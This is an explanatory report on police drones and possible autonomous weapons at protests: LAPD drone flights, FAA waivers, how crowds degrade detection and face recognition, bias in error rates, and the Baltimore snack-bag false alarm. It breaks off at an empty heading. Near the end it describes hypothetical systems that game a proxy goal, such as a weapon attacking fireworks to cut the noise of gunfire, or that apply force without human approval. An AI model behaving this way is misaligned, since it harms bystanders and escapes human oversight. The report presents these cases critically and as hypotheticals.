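# Autonomous drones and weapons at protests: how they fail, how crowds make failure likelier, and what rules are proposed

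## The systems, their degree of autonomy, and what crowd pressure means

Police and military forces use drones (uncrewed aircraft) and, less often, ground robots to watch protests and sometimes to break them up. Most carry only cameras, but some forces have dropped tear gas from drones. A tear gas drone is a remotely operated weapon, meaning a weapon on an uncrewed machine that a person at a distance aims and fires. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human input. There is no confirmed case of anyone using one against a protest. Drones already use a good deal of automation, however, mainly to fly and to follow people, and a packed or hostile crowd makes it harder for that automation to work.

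### The Los Angeles flights

On 31 January 2026, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) launched drones at least 31 times over a large "ICE Out" protest against deportation raids. On 28 March, it launched them 32 times over the area of a large "No Kings" rally against the Trump administration. The counts come from The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026), which used flight data published by the department and its drone supplier, Skydio, and the work of John Wiseman, a software engineer who tracks such flights. Later press accounts repeat these numbers and are not independent counts.

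The aircraft belonged to the department's drone as first responder (DFR) programme. In such programmes, drones launch from fixed docks and fly largely by themselves to an incident, often before officers arrive. On its web page *Drone as First Responder*, the LAPD gives the programme's mission as protecting the lives of citizens and first responders, and writes that the unit "does not patrol with the drones".

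Drones circled from 2 p.m. to 9 p.m. on 28 March. Nine of the flights began before police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5:30 p.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Drones join LAPD helicopters in city skies for standoffs, chases — and surveillance* (2026) reports that each drone stays up for only about half an hour, so the number of launches overstates the number of aircraft. Thirty-two such flights add up to at most 16 hours in the air, enough to keep about two drones over the area for the whole seven hours. That was still a large share of the programme's effort, given that the newspaper found at least 39 flights across the entire city on one day that April.

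Lt. Matthew Jacobs told The Intercept that drones go to protests when the incident commander asks for them, and that "99 percent of the time" the commander is reporting a crime in progress. He added that the department sometimes just "wants to see how big a crowd is". The following week Detective Michael Hackman, who manages the department's drones, told the city's police commissioners that flights over peaceful protests were for "crowd awareness, crowd behavior assessments and crowd size assessments". He linked one flight on 28 March to a report of a person possibly throwing objects, according to The LA Local's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds* (2026).

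The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Police arrested 75 people on 28 March, 74 of them only for failing to disperse, which is odd if reported crimes prompted nearly all the flights. But arrests are a poor measure of crimes committed, and Jacobs was speaking about protests in general, so his figure could still be right. He declined to discuss individual flights.

The flights seem to depart from what the department told the public about the programme, but much less from what it had planned. Its web page is mostly about emergency calls, though it also allows for flights at the request of officers already at a scene. In a planning memo of December 2025, attached to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Request for Donation Valued at $2,100,000.00 from the Los Angeles Police Foundation* (2026), the department proposed to buy two drones that could launch from anywhere in the city, and called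 them a critical tool for "emerging crime trends, special problems and events". So police had events in mind before either protest.

The rules on recording are less clear. Department policy bars officers from filming political assemblies "for the purpose of identifying participants not engaged in unlawful conduct". Jacobs said the cameras record only when a crime is occurring, but according to the department's web page, recording starts when the drone reaches "the location or person of interest". These two accounts conflict when a drone flies over a peaceful march. Hackman did not tell the commissioners whether the 28 March flight he described had recorded members of the crowd.

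Hackman defended the drones by saying they do what police lookouts and helicopters have long done. The comparison has some basis, since the department keeps at least two helicopters up for around 20 hours a day. Caren Kaplan, an emeritus professor at UC Davis who studies policing from the air, told the Los Angeles Times that people can at least identify a police helicopter, and that small drones "can be really pernicious". Katie Inman, a lawyer who used to work at the federal aviation regulator, listed other differences in CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026): drones can fly much lower, hover, track and carry thermal cameras.

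### Which tasks the machine does

In a DFR flight, a person decides to send the drone, and the drone does most of the flying. At present, an Oakland officer has to drive to an emergency with a drone and launch it there. CBS News' *New proposal could see drones arriving before police during Oakland emergencies* describes a proposal under which a trained officer at headquarters would launch one from a rooftop dock as soon as a 911 call comes in.

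Software can also keep the camera on a moving person. Skydio began by selling drones that tracked and filmed athletes doing parkour or snowboarding, and its police products do something similar. In 2025 its chief executive, Adam Bry, demonstrated two officers running eight drones while the software read licence plates and automatically followed people of interest. The company claims that the X10, the model that Los Angeles flies, can detect a person from more than 8,000 feet and identify an individual from more than 2,500. Those figures do not establish how well the camera works over a dense crowd of thousands. It is also not known whether officers used automatic following at either protest. The department's public database lists when, where and for how long a drone flew, but not which functions the operator switched on.

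It helps to break the work of any such system, armed or not, into a loop of six steps:

1. Sense: cameras, thermal imagers or other instruments collect data about the scene.
2. Classify: software or a person labels what is in the data, for instance "person", "vehicle" or "object in hand".
3. Judge: someone, or some program, settles whether what is happening calls for a response, and against whom.
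4. Act: the system applies force or, if it has no weapon, triggers something else, such as a recording or the dispatch of officers.
5. Move: the machine flies or drives, keeps its distance, and returns or lands.
6. Be supervised: a person watches the other five steps and can correct or stop them.

The steps run continuously and overlap. In Los Angeles, the machine handled most of "move" and could have handled part of "classify". People did the judging: the incident commander who asked for the flight, the pilot, and the officers on the ground who could watch the live video.

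Autonomy therefore describes individual steps in a drone's operation, and calling the whole drone "autonomous" obscures which steps it performs without a human. For weapons, the most important steps are choosing the target and releasing the force. The table compares four arrangements by who or what performs those two steps and who or what steers the machine. The first two rows differ only in steering.

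| Arrangement | Who or what flies or steers | Who or what picks the target | Who or what releases force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Person | Person | Person | Drones from which Israeli forces dropped tear gas on protests at the Gaza border in 2018 |
| Automated flight, human firing | Machine, along a set route | Person | Person | The armed MQ-9 Reaper: an autopilot can hold the route while a distant crew aims and fires |
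| Human approval of machine-chosen targets | Either; some are fixed in place | Machine proposes | Person approves | The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that detects people and refers the decision to fire to an operator |
| Full autonomy | Machine | Machine | Machine | The Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for radar signals and dives on their source |

Only the Gaza example comes from a protest. The Harpy attacks radars, which are far easier to recognise than a violent person among peaceful ones. Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 can also fire without approval. Such doubt is typical, because switching from human approval to full autonomy may take only a change of software settings. An observer on the ground could not tell which setting was in use.

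The Los Angeles police drones fly like the systems in the second row, but without the weapon. Skydio now also wants to automate a little of the judgment. Bry has described software that would analyse 911 calls in real time and recommend sending a drone, CalMatters reported. An officer could refuse the recommendation, but the software would make the first assessment of whether the call deserved a response.

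### What a federal waiver permits

Los Angeles has one of many DFR programmes. In April 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sped up its process for granting the waivers these programmes need. By February 2026, over 1,000 public safety agencies had received waivers since the change, according to FAA records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, obtained through a freedom of information request. The FAA had granted 976 waivers in the seven years before the change.

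The agencies in these counts include fire departments and emergency managers as well as police, and not every agency with a waiver has started a programme. Adding the old and new figures would count some agencies twice. A later copy of the FAA's public list has 1,600 entries, but it also counts waivers, so an agency can appear more than once. The Boulder police department, for example, appears twice among 25 consecutive lines.

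The FAA waives the rule that requires a pilot to see and avoid other aircraft from inside the cockpit, which no drone pilot can do. News reports often describe the waivers as permission for autonomy. The Appeal, for example, wrote that agencies had received them "to operate autonomous surveillance drones". The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, says that "DFR is a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", and that people usually use the term to mean a semi-autonomous flight beyond the pilot's sight.

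The agency must instead show another way to prevent collisions. About 87 per cent of applicants rely on flying low, generally at or below 200 feet or close to a building or other obstruction, where other aircraft are unlikely to be. The remaining 13 per cent have electronic detection equipment and may go up to 400 feet. Pilots in both groups may fly the drone out of sight and at night, with no fixed distance limit and no human observer along the route. The waiver lasts four years.

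Two of the conditions directly affect protests. Except in a life-safety emergency, an agency may fly a drone over people only if the drone meets a federal safety category for such flights or has a parachute, or if the agency gets special permission. Propeller guards can replace the parachute on the lightest models. The officials warned that flights over open-air assemblies are "typically not life-safety emergencies", so a department that sends a drone over a march to estimate its size could not easily claim the emergency exception.

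The standard waiver's other condition is that one pilot supervises one drone, and the FAA considers anything else case by case. Bry's demonstration had four drones per officer, so it falls outside those terms.

All of this concerns the risk of aircraft falling on people or hitting one another. In its answers, the FAA sets no limits on what a camera may record, whom software may follow, or whether the drone may carry a weapon. Any such limits have to come from other laws and police policy.

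The clearest gain from these programmes is speed. The LAPD told FOX 11 Los Angeles, for *LAPD drone program assisting in pursuits, locating missing persons*, that it had dispatched drones more than 9,800 times in the first year, and that the drone arrived before patrol officers in 73 per cent of those cases. The evidence that drones reduce the use of force is weaker. Oakland's police chief, James Beere, told CBS News that the approach "has been proven to reduce uses of force". But a February 2026 study from the UC Berkeley Criminal Law and Justice Center, which CalMatters summarised, found faster responses but no evidence of fewer police shootings or less force overall. This undercuts Beere's claim of proof, though it doesn't show that drones make no difference.

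### Crowd pressure

An agency can test a drone thoroughly on single suspects and empty streets and still know little about how it will behave over a demonstration. "Crowd pressure" here means the conditions a crowd imposes on a system: density, occlusion, fast movement, obstruction, hostile acts and shortage of time. Researchers who study crushes use the term more narrowly, for a physical quantity. Each of these conditions affects particular steps of the loop.

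- Density strikes sensing and classification first. People overlap in the image, each takes up fewer pixels, and software that separates bodies well in a car park may merge them or miss them. Density also strikes movement, since a drone in trouble has no empty ground on which to come down, and thousands of phones compete for the networks that may carry its control link.
- Occlusion is the hiding of one person or object from a sensor by another, and it strikes classification. A hand holding a phone and a hand holding a stone can look alike when a shoulder covers half of each. Flying lower does not always help, because a low, slanting view puts more bodies between the camera and the person of interest.
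- Fast movement breaks the connection between judging and acting. Software following one person may switch to another as they cross. Even without such a switch, the person an operator had in mind may be several metres away by the time a projectile or a gas canister lands.
- Obstruction strikes movement. Banners, poles, smoke, parked vehicles and people themselves block routes, for ground robots most of all.
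- Hostile acts can strike every step. Someone may dazzle a camera with a laser, jam a radio link or grab a machine, and a few people throwing bottles can lead an operator to judge everyone around them as violent.
- Shortage of time strikes judgement and supervision. A supervisor with two seconds to look at a screen can do little more than agree with what is on it.

Most of this is inferred from how the machines work, and the size of each effect has to be measured. But there is a recorded case of phones disrupting the control link. In November 2025, as Los Angeles celebrated the Dodgers' World Series win, an LAPD drone sent to help with crowd control lost its connection because of the number of cellphones in the area and hit a sidewalk. The department disclosed the crash in a report to its commissioners, and the Los Angeles Times described it.

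### Three ways to go wrong

The World Series crash was a malfunction, in which the machine stopped doing what its makers and operators intended. No one's judgement about the crowd contributed to it. Three months later a police commander, Bryan Lium, assured the same commissioners that the drones can easily switch between radio frequencies and cell towers to stay connected, as Nathaniel Percy reported in *After 3,000 flights, LAPD moves to scale DFR program citywide*. That may be true on ordinary nights, but switching towers might help very little when a crowd has overloaded every tower nearby.

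A system can also work as designed in a setting where it should not be used. Critics of the drone flights over the "No Kings" rally object that a tool built to reach emergencies spent hours above a lawful assembly. Nothing in the public record suggests that the drones failed. Better engineering would not resolve the critics' objection and might strengthen it, since a drone with a longer battery life and a sharper camera could watch more people for longer.

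Deliberate misuse means that an operator knowingly uses a working machine for an end that the rules forbid, such as identifying peaceful marchers or driving gas into people who are already leaving. There is no proof of this in the Los Angeles flights. The closest case in California did not involve protests. Sonoma County began flying drones in 2019 to enforce its property codes, and the American Civil Liberties Union later found hundreds of warrantless searches over private yards, homes and windows, according to CalMatters. The county settled the resulting lawsuit in 2026 and promised to obtain warrants or consent for residential inspections. Whether this was deliberate misuse is arguable, because the county had published no policy that an operator could knowingly break.

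Footage can look identical in all but the first of these situations, so distinguishing misplaced use from misuse requires records of who ordered a flight, why, and what happened to the video. Los Angeles publishes flight times and paths but has not published the commanders' reasons for its protest flights.

### What is confirmed and what is feared

Flight data and LAPD officers confirm that police in the United States have watched protests with camera drones that fly much of the way by themselves. Federal agencies have also watched protests with much larger aircraft. Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, acknowledged flying Predator drones above the Los Angeles protests of June 2025 in support of immigration enforcement, in a statement that 404 Media published in *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*. palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol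 to protest surveillance* identifies them as MQ-9s and reports that this was the first time since 2020 that such military-grade drones had flown over American demonstrators. The armed Reaper has the same airframe, but the drones over Los Angeles were used for surveillance. Remotely operated tear gas drones have also been confirmed outside the United States.

A weapon that picks out protesters and fires on them without a person's decision is feared but still hypothetical, as is a system in which software picks people in a crowd and an officer approves each shot. The parts exist separately, with automatic following in police drones and target selection in military weapons. Official definitions also allow more automation than anyone now uses. In a draft policy, the San Francisco Police Department (2026) defined its drones as aircraft "controlled remotely or autonomously", so a drone that needed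 no pilot would already count as ordinary police equipment.

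## How crowds reduce the accuracy of detection

Software goes through several steps before it raises an alarm about someone in a crowd. A detector finds the people in the image, and a tracker links each of them from one frame to the next. Some systems then estimate each person's pose, meaning the positions of the head, joints and limbs. A classifier uses the pose, or the image itself, to label an action such as punching or an object such as a gun, and gives the label a score. If the score passes the operator's threshold, the system raises an alarm. Mistakes in early steps can cause mistakes in later ones. If the detector misses a person, the classifier cannot recognise a weapon in that person's hand, and if the pose estimate misplaces an elbow, the classifier can mistake a wave for a punch.

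Crowds interfere with each of these steps, but researchers have measured the effect better in some settings than in others. The best figures come from face recognition on shopping streets, with cameras near ground level. Conclusions about drones over protests rest on staged experiments, public benchmarks and a good deal of inference.

### "Eye in the Sky"

In *Eye in the Sky*, Singh, Patil and Omkar (2018) described one of the first systems to run most of this chain on drone images. They flew a small Parrot drone at heights of 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres and filmed 25 people, aged 18 to 25, acting out five kinds of violence: punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting and strangling. They collected 2,000 images with two to ten people in each. People appear 10,863 times across the images and are acting violently in 5,124 of those appearances.

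An existing detector, trained on everyday photographs, found 97.2 per cent of the people. Another network marked 14 points on each body, and a classifier used the angles between the limbs to assign one of the five violent labels or a neutral one. The classifier was right 88.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for an older method. The team appears to have tested it only on people the detector had already found, so the whole system probably labelled about 86 per cent of people correctly.

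Accuracy fell as the number of violent people in the image rose. It was 94.1 per cent with one violent person, 90.6 with two, 88.3 with three, 87.8 with four and 84.0 with five. The share of wrong labels nearly tripled over that range. Singh and colleagues suggested that the detector was missing people or that the pose estimates were getting worse, but they did not separate the two causes.

Five people is far fewer than a crowd, and the test was also easier than a real protest in other ways. The team split the body images at random between training and testing, so the same 25 actors almost certainly appeared in both. Nearly half the people in the images were violent, a much higher share than at any ordinary protest. The results also do not show how often the system labelled a neutral person as violent, the error that matters most to a peaceful marcher.

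The drone also flew far lower than police drones usually do. A person 1.7 metres tall, standing 8 metres from that camera, is about 150 pixels tall in the image. At 60 metres, the same person is about 20 pixels tall. Most American DFR programmes plan to fly at or below 200 feet, which is roughly 60 metres. A sharper camera or a zoom lens can restore the detail, but zooming narrows the view, so the operator sees fewer people at a time.

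Crowds also slowed the system. It processed 16 images per second with two people in view and 5 with ten. If each extra person kept adding the same delay, an image of 1,000 people would take about 17 seconds to process. Processors are much faster now, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of people in view.

### Finding and following people

Objects about 20 pixels in size are common in research on aerial images. *Local Information Matters* (2025) gives figures for two public datasets. In TinyPerson, which shows people from a long distance, 73 per cent of them are smaller than 20 pixels. In AI-TOD, a set of aerial photographs, more than 86 per cent of the objects are smaller than 16 pixels. Software may still be able to count people at that size, but the image contains almost no detail that would help it identify what someone is holding.

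Researchers have built many more datasets since 2018. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of work, describes their rapid growth and a series of competitions in detecting, tracking and counting people from drones. Many of the datasets serve narrow purposes, such as farm work or finding swimmers at sea. A detector trained to find swimmers in open water may do much worse at finding marchers under banners, because the scene differs from its training data. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

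The usual remedy for darkness is to add a thermal camera, which works at night and through some kinds of smoke. But a body stands out less against hot tarmac, and heat from a fire can hide the people near it. *MQCODet* (2026) presents a detector for tiny pedestrians that uses paired colour and thermal images and takes account of the quality of each. One of the test sets, with 6,125 image pairs, includes figures that the annotators marked as "uncertain". The benchmark's rules exclude these figures from both training and scoring. This is reasonable when comparing detectors, since nobody knows the right answer, but it removes some of the hardest cases, which a drone over a protest would still have to deal with.

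*Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) introduces a dataset of crowds filmed from the air. Because strict rules limit drone flights over crowds, the clips come from public video sites and show places such as shopping streets and tourist attractions. This dataset also limits occlusion, because it includes only clips in which people's heads are distinguishable, which required a moderate height and a steep enough camera angle. At a protest, umbrellas would hide people's heads, and a single banner can cover a whole row of people.

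Newer detectors are almost certainly better than the 2018 one at detecting small figures. But their benchmark scores probably still overstate how well they would work over a packed march, because the benchmark compilers chose scenes that people could label.

Tracking adds a different kind of error when someone passes behind a banner or another marcher. The tracker must then match the person who comes out to the right record. It may start a new record and count one person twice, or attach the old record to somebody else. If the old record is labeled "armed", that label moves to the wrong person.

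Broken tracks occur even on an ordinary street. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that the software occasionally logged one walk past the cameras as several appearances, because something had blocked the view or two cameras had seen the same person. Staff at the laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, had to merge the duplicates before they could calculate error rates, but a live system has to merge them while the crowd is still moving.

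### Recognising actions and objects

Pose estimation is least accurate at the wrist, which matters a great deal for recognising violence. In *Eye in the Sky*, the network placed the shoulder within five pixels of its true position about 95 per cent of the time, but the wrist only about 60 per cent. In a dense crowd, other bodies hide arms and legs, and flagpoles and umbrella handles add straight lines that software could confuse with limbs. Masks matter little at this step because most of the information comes from the limbs.

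Similar poses are hard to tell apart even in a clear view. The system scored lowest on shooting (82 per cent) and strangling (85 per cent), and Singh and colleagues attribute this to how alike the two look. Both can involve outstretched arms, as can filming the police with a phone.

More varied training data should help. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) lists much larger datasets of human actions, including UAV-Human, with 67,428 recorded sequences of 119 people, and MEVA, with 9,300 hours of video from drones and ground cameras. But there seems to be no published test of violence recognition over a real protest, so nobody knows how much the 84 per cent figure from 2018 has improved.

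*Crowd Scene Analysis using Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) cites a 2012 method called Violent Flows, which looks for violence in how movement across the whole image changes, without separating bodies. This may suit a dense crowd better than pose estimation, but it can only indicate that violence may be happening, and an officer would still have to find out who was responsible. Police in Europe have begun to try related tools. According to TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*, the 2024 Paris Olympics served as a testing ground for software that flags events such as crowd surges, weapons and falls. Chloé Berthélémy of the digital-rights network EDRi called such software "fundamentally unreliable".

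### The snack bag in Baltimore County

One recorded case of mistaken object recognition happened at a school in Maryland, with fixed cameras and no significant crowd. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was chatting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, with an empty Doritos bag in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The search turned up only the bag.

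Software from Omnilert had flagged the object as a possible gun. The software searches images from about 7,000 cameras across the county's schools, and people review what it finds. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation. A school spokesperson said the principal had not known that the security office had cleared the alert.

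Omnilert spokesperson Blake Mitchell told The Baltimore Banner that the company's monitoring team had looked at the image and forwarded it because it closely resembled a gun. He blamed the resemblance on the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, and said that it still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, disagreed, saying "It looked like a bag of chips." The company will not release the image, citing privacy, so outsiders cannot judge the resemblance for themselves.

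Spokespersons for the company and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. The police said that officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that county officials called for a review. The school system later promised to remind staff every year how to handle alerts.

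The claim that the software "worked as intended" is defensible only if the software is meant to flag doubtful cases for people to check. The alert was still a false positive, an alarm about a person or object that is not what the system reports, and Omnilert's reviewers accepted it. The breakdown in communication then led to the armed response. A drone over a march would film thousands of phones, bottles, cans and snack bags, which would often be half hidden and appear smaller in the image.

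### Setting the threshold

Lowering an alarm threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms. The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from live face recognition, which compares faces in a video feed with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for.

In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff among ordinary shoppers. Testers later ran the videos against a list containing the volunteers' photographs and roughly 180,000 police custody images, so they knew which matches were right. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) used the videos to test NEC's NeoFace, the software that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police were using. The National Physical Laboratory reused them in 2026 to test Corsight Apollo 4, with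 the results below.

| Corsight threshold | Volunteers correctly recognised | False-alert rate, list of 180,000 | Expected false-alert rate, list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | None observed | Below 1 in 20,000 |

The laboratory estimated the figures in the last column by dividing the observed rates by ten, because a list one-tenth as long offers about one-tenth as many chances of a false match.

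*When the state never forgets*, in The New Indian Express, reports that police in Delhi used live face recognition at a recent youth-led protest, and that earlier disclosures showed the force treating matches above 80 per cent similarity as positive. That threshold is a similarity score, not the probability that a match is correct. The share of matches that are correct depends on the software, the images, the watchlist and the people walking past.

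### What crowding did to face recognition

Mansfield also measured the effect of crowding. NeoFace recognised 91 per cent of volunteers when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85 per cent when the flow was heavier. A march of 10,000 people passing one point in an hour would average 167 people a minute, more than twice that rate.

On the busiest day, the software recognised 77 per cent of volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres and 91 per cent of taller ones. Mansfield suggested that people in front blocked the camera's view of shorter volunteers. Most of the volunteers aged 20 or under were police cadets who all attended that day, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age, height and crowding.

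Corsight's recognition rate on the same videos did not fall steadily as crowds grew. It was 85.4 per cent on the busiest day, but slightly lower, at 84.2 per cent, on the quietest of the four London days. Its highest rate, 93.3 per cent, came on a busier day than the quietest one. Crowding clearly made NeoFace less accurate, but lighting, camera position and differences between the volunteers probably matter too, and not every system responds in the same way.

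The volunteers were also more helpful than protesters would be. The testers asked them not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera and not to bunch together. At a protest, people face in every direction and some cover their faces. In *Masking protest*, Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, calls masks "a simple expedient for avoiding recognition". He adds that hundreds of people in similar dark clothing raise different problems from one person in a balaclava, who may attract attention.

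Operators can recover some missed faces by relaxing the software's settings, but this can also add false matches. During the Cardiff trial, extreme heat made the cameras malfunction, and the replacement produced smaller faces at worse angles. Recognition dropped until the testers set the software to accept such faces. Relaxing similar settings for the London videos also improved recognition, but some of the extra faces were of poor quality and more likely to match the wrong person. Mansfield notes that when many people are in view, live systems may have to process fewer faces per frame or fewer frames to keep up with the video.

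### Why most alarms can be wrong

A detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose that 20 people in a crowd of 10,000 are armed. As an illustration, take a detector that finds 90 per cent of armed people (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unarmed people (its false-positive rate). It would flag about 18 armed people and 100 unarmed people.

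The detector finds 18 of the 20 armed people. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,980, or about 100 people. Only 18 of roughly 118 alarms are right, which is about 15 per cent. In general:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × armed people) ÷ (sensitivity × armed people + false-positive rate × unarmed people)

If crowding lowers sensitivity to 80 per cent and raises the false-positive rate to 3 per cent, the detector finds 16 armed people and flags about 299 unarmed ones. About 5 per cent of its alarms are then correct. The rise in the false-positive rate causes most of this loss of accuracy. If sensitivity fell to 80 per cent but the false-positive rate stayed at 1 per cent, about 14 per cent of alarms would still be correct.

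Staged tests can mislead for the same reason. *Eye in the Sky* uses a dataset in which nearly half the people are violent. At the first pair of rates, about 99 per cent of alarms on such a dataset would be right. In the crowd of 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.18 per cent, or 1 in 550 people, for even half the alarms to be right.

A video system also checks each person many times. If it checked each unarmed person ten times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, it would wrongly flag nearly 10 per cent of them at least once. In practice the errors would not be independent, since a bag that resembles a gun in one frame will often resemble one in the next. Requiring a detection in several frames before flagging someone would therefore remove brief errors more easily than those caused by objects that keep resembling guns.

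### The record on British streets

False alarms in live face recognition can become very rare. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and recorded ten false alerts, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. A motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives 12 for 2025. South East Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

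Similar evidence from a dense crowd comes from Greater Manchester Police, which used live facial recognition at a Caribbean carnival that drew tens of thousands of people in August 2026. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reported that the system produced 34 alerts and, according to the force, no misidentifications. A carnival crowd is usually friendlier and less masked than a hostile protest, but the result suggests that crowds don't always produce many false matches.

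Even when a system has a low false-alert rate, most or all of its alerts can be wrong if few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. These figures imply a false-alert rate close to the Met's.

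Low false-alert rates come partly from strict thresholds, which make the software miss more people. The Metropolitan Police says it typically uses a threshold of 0.64 on NeoFace's scale. In Mansfield's test, the software produced no false alerts at that setting but recognised only 79 per cent of the volunteers. Police cannot count such misses from their ordinary records, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. In a University of Cambridge test with nearly 200 volunteers during an Essex Police deployment, the software identified only around half of those on the watchlist, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. False identifications were again extremely rare.

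Weapon or violence detection is unlikely to match these false-alert rates. Face recognition starts with a clear photograph of each wanted person and compares it with faces in a place the police have chosen. A drone used to detect guns or punches has no such reference image. It must recognise a broad category of objects or movements from an awkward angle, and innocent objects and gestures can look similar.

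### Who bears the errors

Error rates can differ greatly between groups, which a single accuracy figure does not show. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, only three volunteers had false alerts, too few to compare groups. At a threshold of 40, with the full list of 180,000 photographs, the false-alert rate was 10.24 per cent for Black women and 0.24 per cent for white women. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised overall correct recognition from 89.3 to 95.4 per cent, so Black women would bear most of the harm for a fairly small gain. Operational watchlists are shorter, which lowers false-alert rates for all groups, but the laboratory still judged the system inequitable at a threshold of 50 with a list of 18,000.

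Searches of recorded images show a similar pattern. Eastern Eye reports that tests of the software used with the UK's Police National Database, at a lower accuracy setting, found false-positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). These searches happen after an event, so the rates do not apply to live cameras.

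Eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras falsely flagged on London's streets were Black. The force told BBC News that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If a third were Black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black about 0.3 per cent of the time. If half were Black, the figure would be about 5.5 per cent. Random variation is therefore a convincing explanation only if Black people made up around half of those scanned. Even if it does not explain the imbalance, the software may not be the whole cause, since a watchlist with many Black faces creates more opportunities for a false match for Black passers-by.

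The rate of correct matches can also differ between groups. The Cambridge test in Essex found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than people from other ethnic groups, and more likely to identify men than women, Computer Weekly reported. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the data protection regulator revealed that Essex Police had paused its use of live face recognition. The force later said it believed an updated algorithm had corrected the problem. If the software misses white suspects more often, Black suspects face a higher chance of arrest for the same conduct, even when the matches are correct.

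Neither of the two National Physical Laboratory studies analysed errors by disability. Mansfield's height result gives some reason for concern, because wheelchair users sit lower than most people standing nearby, who could easily hide them from a street camera. The risk of false alarms may be greater with weapon and violence detectors, because a crutch or white cane is a long object in the hand, and software trained on young actors could mistake an involuntary movement for a blow. These are inferences from how the systems work, and testing them would require disabled volunteers in realistic crowds.

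## Judging whether force is warranted, and how errors escalate

Even when a camera system correctly detects a gun, a raised arm or a running person, someone still has to decide whether police should use force. That requires judging what the person intends, whether harm is about to happen, whether something milder would prevent it, and who else might get hurt. One image often fits several answers. A man holding a stone may be about to throw it, or he may have just taken it from someone who was. A woman running at a police line may be attacking it or getting away from a gas canister that landed behind her.

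Police officers also misjudge such scenes, and there is little direct evidence on whether a machine would do better or worse. Most of the debate rests on arguments, invented scenarios and tests in other settings. When a system makes a mistake at a protest, the crowd reacts and the system then has to judge that reaction, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with a lone suspect.

### Toy guns and fireworks

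Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, described a scenario in which a drone's detections are accurate but its response is wrong. People are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, and a police officer sends a drone in first. The drone's camera detects a woman shooting a rifle at a man, and the drone fires a Taser at her. She was holding a rifle-shaped object and shooting at him, but they were both playing.

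The scenario doesn't establish that a drone would do worse than an officer, because it is hypothetical and such scenes deceive people too. Colledanchise cites a case in Sweden in which three officers shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun. The scenario does suggest that a sharper camera would not be enough, since a good replica looks like a rifle at any resolution. Much of the harm also comes from how quickly the imagined drone goes from detection to force. If it had called out a warning, or sent the picture to the officer and waited, the players could have put their guns down.

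A system can also go wrong because its designers gave it a poor goal. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a weapon tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone. It starts attacking construction sites and celebratory fireworks because removing any loud noise improves its score. This example is also hypothetical and not based on an experiment. But people do set off fireworks at protests, and a police system would need some measurable proxy for "violence". If it used thrown objects per minute, it would count water bottles that marchers toss to one another.

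### Human Rights Watch's argument

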